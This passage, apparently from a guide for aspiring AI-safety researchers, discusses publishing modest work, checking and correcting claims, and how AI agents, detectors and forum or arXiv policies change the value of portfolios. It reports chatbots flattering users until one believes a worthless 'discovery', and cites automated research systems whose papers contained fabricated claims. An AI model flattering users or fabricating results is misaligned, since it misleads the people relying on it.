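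Nanda defended research on such methods because nobody yet knew which of them would damage the tools for checking models. He worried more about methods that regularly retrain the probe, since these might gradually make a model impossible to probe. One critic replied that companies would adopt any useful method unless it was already proven harmful, and that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

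Little of this applies to a probe on quiz questions. But if the engineer finds something that might make models much more capable or harder to monitor, she should show it to an experienced safety researcher before posting it.

### The cost of publishing nothing

Secrecy has drawbacks for companies as well as individuals. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of leading AI companies who said some safety research remains unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns. The paper accepts that companies should withhold some dangerous results, but outsiders can't easily tell those from results that are merely embarrassing.

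The engineer would lose criticism first. Without the commenter's question about obscure subjects, she might have started a second project believing her method worked much better than it did.

She would also have nothing to show employers. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 905 had no strong project, and 50 of those were able to do the job. Suppose that 25 of these 50 publish something modest, and so do 171 of the 855 less able applicants. The chance that someone is able is then:

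- with a modest post: 25/196 ≈ 13%
- with nothing: 25/709 ≈ 3.5%

A modest post helps here because able people are more likely to publish one. If half of the less able applicants also published one, the two chances would be equal, at about 5.5%, and the post would make no difference. It would count against her only if less able people were more likely than able people to publish modest work.

A perfectionist can easily justify not posting, because there is always another model to try. The engineer could set a date for posting and use the remaining time to check her main claim. If she hasn't tested a second model by then, she can say so in the post. Nanda tried a more extreme remedy for the same problem by posting every day for a month.

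### Checking, hedging and correcting

The easiest protection is to show someone a draft before posting it. Through a quick check that Nanda suggested, Kantamneni and Engels discovered that ordinary probes could also find problems in their datasets. "What do you think?" tends to get a polite answer, so the engineer might ask, "What is the simplest explanation for this result that I haven't ruled out?" If she doesn't know any researchers, she can ask a language model. Nanda suggests telling it that somebody else wrote the work, because models tend to flatter authors.

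She can then state how confident she is in each claim. dmz labelled one section of the Redwood follow-up "quick analysis" and another "informed speculation". The engineer could write, "I'm about 90% sure the probe beats topic and length on this model, but I doubt it would work in ordinary conversations." This helps only if the title is equally cautious, since many readers won't read past the first sentence.

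For causal claims, Lin and Liu propose that researchers say in the abstract that the claim is causal, name the method meant to establish it, and list the assumptions it depends on. They also propose testing at least one assumption and explaining what would change if it were false. If the engineer later tries to change the model's behaviour using the direction her probe found, she could test one assumption by trying several random directions of the same size. If those work equally well, the effect isn't specific to her direction.

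When she finds an error, she should add a prominent correction to the post and leave the original claim visible: "Correction, 12 March: I originally compared the probe only with guessing. A simple classifier using topic and length gets 72%, so the probe's lead is 9 points, not 31." Deleting the post would not help people who had already read it. She should also write to anyone she knows is building on the result, since they may never look at the post again.

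## What is a portfolio worth when AI can write the text and the code?

The engineer spent about three weeks on her probe project, including the post, the repository and the short paper. With a current coding agent, she could probably have produced a first version of all three in a weekend. Someone who had never heard of a probe could probably have done the same, and an employer who sees only the finished work may not be able to tell the two apart.

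### What AI agents can do with the usual pieces

An explanation of a paper is now the easiest portfolio piece to produce. A leading model can summarize a paper in seconds, come up with examples and answer follow-up questions, so a competent explanation is weak evidence that its author understood the research.

Models are also very good at code. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on hard tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. By comparison, tidying a small repository takes a person a day or two at most.

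Models do worse when the task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How well AI agents can replicate a paper depends a lot on what the original researchers released. If their code is public and works, agents can usually rerun it and recover the published numbers. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *RECLAIM* that CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, no longer separates the best models. They built a harder test from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, giving each agent the paper, anything its authors had released, a target result and a budget of computing time. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with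 code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

An applicant using AI could do better than this. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, none of them among the strongest available, and ran each one once per paper without supervision. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An applicant who noticed this could tell the agent to check.

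There is little recent evidence on how agents compare with people at this. A review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a test from early 2025 in which the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine learning papers and humans scored 41%. The review found no later results for that test, and models have improved a lot since then. It also describes an AI system whose original papers human reviewers rated on a par with accepted conference papers.

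A paper can look finished without being sound. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of 45 manuscripts that six automated research systems produced. An automated reviewer accepted ten, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

The quality of a project may also depend on which model the applicant could use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task, but a gap that large between two applicants could easily hide a difference in ability. An employer comparing their projects should therefore ask which tools each applicant used.

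### How much one project now moves the estimate

In the earlier example, half of the 100 able applicants had a strong project and so did 5% of the 900 others, so seeing one raised the estimate from 10% to about 53%. Suppose AI tools now allow 25% of the less able applicants to show a project that looks just as strong. That makes 225 people instead of 45:

P(able | project) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.05 / 0.275 ≈ 0.18

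A project still nearly doubles the estimated chance that an applicant is able, but an employer who interviewed every applicant with a project would need 275 interviews, up from 95, to meet the same 50 able people.

Able applicants can use the same tools, of course, and employers can ask for more. The table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions, all of them invented:

| Situation | Able applicants with a project | Others with a project | Chance of being able, with a project | Chance of being able, without one |
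|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| AI helps only the less able | 50% | 25% | 18% | 6.9% |
| AI helps both groups | 90% | 25% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Employers expect a harder project | 40% | 3% | 60% | 6.4% |

If AI helps both groups, a project is worth less than it used to be, but having none looks much worse. Applicants may then feel they have to publish something even though it will barely distinguish them. In the last row, employers look for a project that an able person can finish with AI but most others still can't, so having one again helps distinguish able applicants.

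### What happened to written job applications

The best evidence that AI can ruin a hiring signal comes from freelance programming. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job description, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

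Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success among the people they hired. Among proposals written with the AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

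Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is the worst case, and part of the effect came from prices. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lost to cheaper bidders once employers couldn't recognize their ability. Alignment applicants don't usually compete by offering to work for less.

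A proposal is also only a few paragraphs long, while a project gives an employer code to run and choices to ask about. The two are most alike when the employer only skims. If the recruiter looks only at the engineer's title and tidy README, he is relying on the parts that AI has made easy to produce.

### AI-written answers at MATS

MATS checked the written answers in its summer 2026 applications with Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated). According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check (37%) had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or higher. Pangram flagged about half of the answers to the technical governance questions and a third or more of the answers on the empirical track, but only 7% to 12% of the writing samples, the part of the application most like a portfolio.

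Nearly all applicants had to explain their top three choices in the exercise on ranking AI risks. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 430 of these explanations and classed 1,546 as human-written. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the flagged applicants and 9.7% of the others. With groups this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The applicants flagged for using AI may have done worse because their answers were weaker, not because anyone penalized them for using it. Their average composite score was 1.47, compared with 1.69 for the others, and a low composite kept people from reaching the mentors. People who leave an answer to a chatbot may also have less experience or less interest in the programme, in which case they would have done worse even if they had written every word themselves. MATS acknowledges that its data can't separate a penalty from weaker content, but still recommends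 a clearer policy on the grounds that the "current implicit penalty seems to work". It could test for a penalty by showing reviewers the same answers with and without the flag.

MATS's test of research taste provides stronger evidence of a penalty. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 of the 393 people who took the test were labelled "Cheated" for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average of the people labelled "Exceeds expectations". But mentors ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top group. Since the scores were so similar, the label probably made the difference, and without it the mentors might have taken the 24 for some of their best candidates.

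### How far to trust a detector

A detector can miss AI text or flag human text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, two other commercial detectors and an open-source one. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that another program had altered to seem human. It was the only one of the four that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

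At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 10 of 2,104 people if each submitted one text. MATS counted anyone with at least one flagged answer, so the risk of a false flag rises with the number of answers. If each person submitted five answers and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, which comes to 52 people. Pangram flagged 772, so most of them had probably used AI, unless the newer models of 2026 have made Pangram much less accurate.

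A detector's score can't show how an applicant used AI. One applicant might have written an answer in imperfect English and asked ChatGPT to correct it, while another pasted in the question and copied the reply. MATS warns that Pangram may flag the first applicant too. Jabarian and Imas similarly note that when rules allow grammar correction, a detector may not be able to tell permitted uses from prohibited ones. An employer who rejects everyone above a threshold will therefore lose some applicants who did their own thinking, and is probably more likely to lose those whose first language isn't English.

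### What employers allow

Neel Nanda strongly recommended that applicants to his 2025 MATS stream use language models for code, writing or anything else, because he wanted to see how well they would do with the tools they would actually use. But he held them responsible for the quality of their work and said he would reject documents that read like "LLM slop".

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft of their résumé and application answers themselves, then lets them use Claude to improve the drafts and prepare for interviews. They may use AI during take-home tests and live interviews only if Anthropic says so. Google DeepMind's safety team, by contrast, expects candidates to use coding agents in its engineering interviews.

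A ban on AI in a take-home test is hard to enforce, because the employer can't see what the applicant is doing. An employer could allow AI and change the task instead. METR's pilot suggests a fair format, in which everyone gets the same problem, time limit and model. The employer could also choose a task that models do badly, such as designing a new evaluation, or working out which conclusions still hold in an AI-written analysis that contains several mistakes. Such a task needs regular updating, since next year's model may find all the mistakes.

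An interview about the applicant's own project costs the employer less. The interviewer might ask the applicant why she recorded the model's activity before the reply rather than after it, what she would expect from a larger model, and which result she trusts least. He could then open her code and ask what would happen if she removed a particular line, a question she could answer without having typed the line herself.

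Suppose 80% of able applicants with a project can defend it in conversation, and 15% of the others can. Of the 275 people with projects in the earlier calculation, 40 able applicants and about 34 others would pass, which raises the estimated chance that an applicant is able from 18% to 54%. With these made-up figures, a portfolio plus a good conversation is roughly as informative as a portfolio alone was before AI. The interview should be structured, since an informal chat may reward confident talkers.

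### The rules on LessWrong and arXiv

LessWrong used to allow AI help if the author spent at least a minute on every 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post. The author also had to verify everything and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators applied these rules fairly consistently to new users but very unevenly to established ones.

In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the site's rules so that authors must put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. This includes text that a person wrote and an AI substantially rewrote, or the reverse. The rule doesn't cover light editing, research help or code. The site automatically rejects posts whose unmarked text scores too high on its AI detector, and moderators are unlikely to approve a new user's first post if it consists mostly of AI blocks. The engineer could therefore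 let an agent write her whole repository, but she would have to write the post about it herself.

According to the site, a post is a kind of testimony. If a reader asks the engineer why she is so confident that her probe beats the baseline, she should be able to answer. She may not be able to if a model chose the word "clearly" and she didn't notice. An employer who reads a post to learn how its author thinks also wants the author to be able to explain its claims.

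Nanda objected in the comments. He often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up in his style and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written, and suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as fully as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people, including some established users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they did. But the moderators said that Nanda's posts were fine and that all four posts he listed had scored zero on the detector.

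The EA Forum tried relying on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some added unnecessary notices, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026, the Forum announced a trial of automatic labels based on Pangram scores.

arXiv permits AI tools if authors disclose them, but each author is responsible for everything in the paper. Since May 2026 it has threatened a one-year ban for anyone who submits unchecked AI output. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", in the words of its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted by CERN Courier. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting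 AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). A careful person could also remove the invented references and leave the invented results.

The number of papers is also a problem. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to nearly 9,000 support requests (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. It has complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and single studies split into several articles (quoted in Gault, 2026, 404 Media).

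The limit will rarely affect someone with one project. The engineer may have more trouble with an earlier rule, under which arXiv's computer science section only takes review articles that have already been peer reviewed. That could rule out a long distillation. She still needs an endorser, and moderators busy with weak papers may take days or weeks longer to get to hers.

### People who think a chatbot has helped them make a discovery

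Some people who submit worthless research sincerely believe in it. Suppose a man with no research experience asks a chatbot whether his idea for detecting dishonest models is new. The chatbot praises the idea, names it and suggests equations. He asks for code, which runs and prints encouraging numbers. Three weeks later he has a 30-page paper and has started writing to AI companies, but he can't explain the equations without the chatbot's help.

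A model's tendency to flatter can get worse over a long conversation, because each reply builds on the ones before it. The result also looks like research, and a person without training might reasonably take working code and formal notation as signs that the idea is sound, since until recently both took some skill to produce.

The chatbot's praise is weak evidence because it praises bad ideas almost as often as good ones. Suppose 1% of such ideas are any good, and the chatbot is enthusiastic about 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. After hearing its praise, the man should raise his estimate from 1% to about 1.2%, so the praise doesn't justify feeling almost certain.

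He can get a more useful answer by opening a new conversation and presenting the idea as someone else's, as Nanda suggests for drafts. He should also write down what result would prove him wrong, then run the test. He isn't ready to publish the idea until he can explain it to a knowledgeable person without the chatbot open.

In *policy for llm writing on lesswrong*, a forum moderator wrote that language models make it easy for many people to submit material without checking whether it is true and relevant. The occasional submission is good, but moderators can't examine every one closely enough to find it. They also can't assume that all AI-assisted findings are nonsense, because AI systems now produce some papers as good as those at conferences.

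An applicant who makes this mistake can hurt other newcomers' chances as well as his own, because a researcher who has opened ten such emails may not open the engineer's.

### Do references replace portfolios?

One view is that portfolios will lose most of their value and references will replace them. The earlier example partly supports this. The mentor's endorsement, which multiplied the odds by twelve, now raises the estimate for someone with a project from 18% to 73%. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 already preferred this kind of evidence.

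But people need a way to get the reference. Suppose a fellowship has 20 places and picks at random among applicants with strong-looking projects. If the number of those applicants rises from 95 to 275, an able applicant's chance of a place falls from 21% to 7%. Fellowships don't choose at random, but if their readers can't tell the projects apart, they will probably fall back on universities, former employers and personal connections, which self-taught researchers lack.

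The more hopeful view is that AI raises the standard for portfolios, but a good one can still lead to a job. Someone who knows what to ask can now attempt work that used to need a team or years of programming experience. Avasthi (2026) makes this argument in objecting to arXiv's limit on submissions. She writes that a person with AI tools can get from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She had Claude organize her complaints into a draft, argued with Claude and revised the text, and said so at the top.

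*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted in November 2026, is an example of such a project. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's estimates depend on its figures for how long people take to do each task. METR had treated these figures as exact, although some came from only a few attempts or from a rough guess. In the reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also described a possible bias that couldn't be tested with the public data, and asked METR for the data to test it.

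According to a note at the top, AI wrote practically all the code, the author and AI developed the ideas for the analysis together, and the author wrote the whole post. An employer who read the note would give the author little credit for the programming. The post is still good evidence that its author can find a weak point in an influential result, and an interviewer can use the note to decide what to ask about.

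The two views differ mainly on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between what able and less able people can produce. AI has clearly narrowed the gap for distillations, tidy code and reruns of published experiments. METR's results suggest that judgement still separates people, so a project that depends on judgement should keep more of its value. That advantage may not last, since models are improving at tasks that need judgement too. Even a project that only an able person could have done doesn't help if nobody has time to look at it closely. A self-taught researcher therefore needs both a harder project and a reader who will ask about it, so short work tests and interviews are now more important to her.

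### What is still hard to fake

A model can produce good code on request more easily than a good choice of question. It can list 50 project ideas, and some may be excellent, but the applicant still has to recognize which. She can show how she chose by naming two ideas she rejected and explaining why. A reader should still ask her about them, because a model can write a convincing account of ideas that nobody considered.

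A record of catching errors is better evidence, particularly when the agent made them. The engineer might write, "The agent reported 86%. I thought that was too high for such a small model, looked for duplicates and found 31." An employer can check this by running the code with and without the duplicates. A change history alone is weaker evidence than it once was, because an agent can produce 40 small commits in a few minutes, including a staged mistake and its correction, and the author can set their dates.

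Understanding is much harder to fake in a live conversation, at least when the interviewer can be sure that nobody is feeding the applicant answers. The applicant has to respond to objections she hasn't prepared for. But somebody with expertise has to spend half an hour on each person, so few applicants get this far.

A record over several years is also difficult to invent afterwards, especially if other people took part in it. A forum stores the date of each comment, and a maintainer who argued with the engineer about a pull request in 2024 can remember the argument. If the engineer criticized a popular result before it failed to hold up, or corrected her own post before anyone asked, a reader can see when she did it. Someone who started last month has no such record, however able she is, so the conversation matters most for her.
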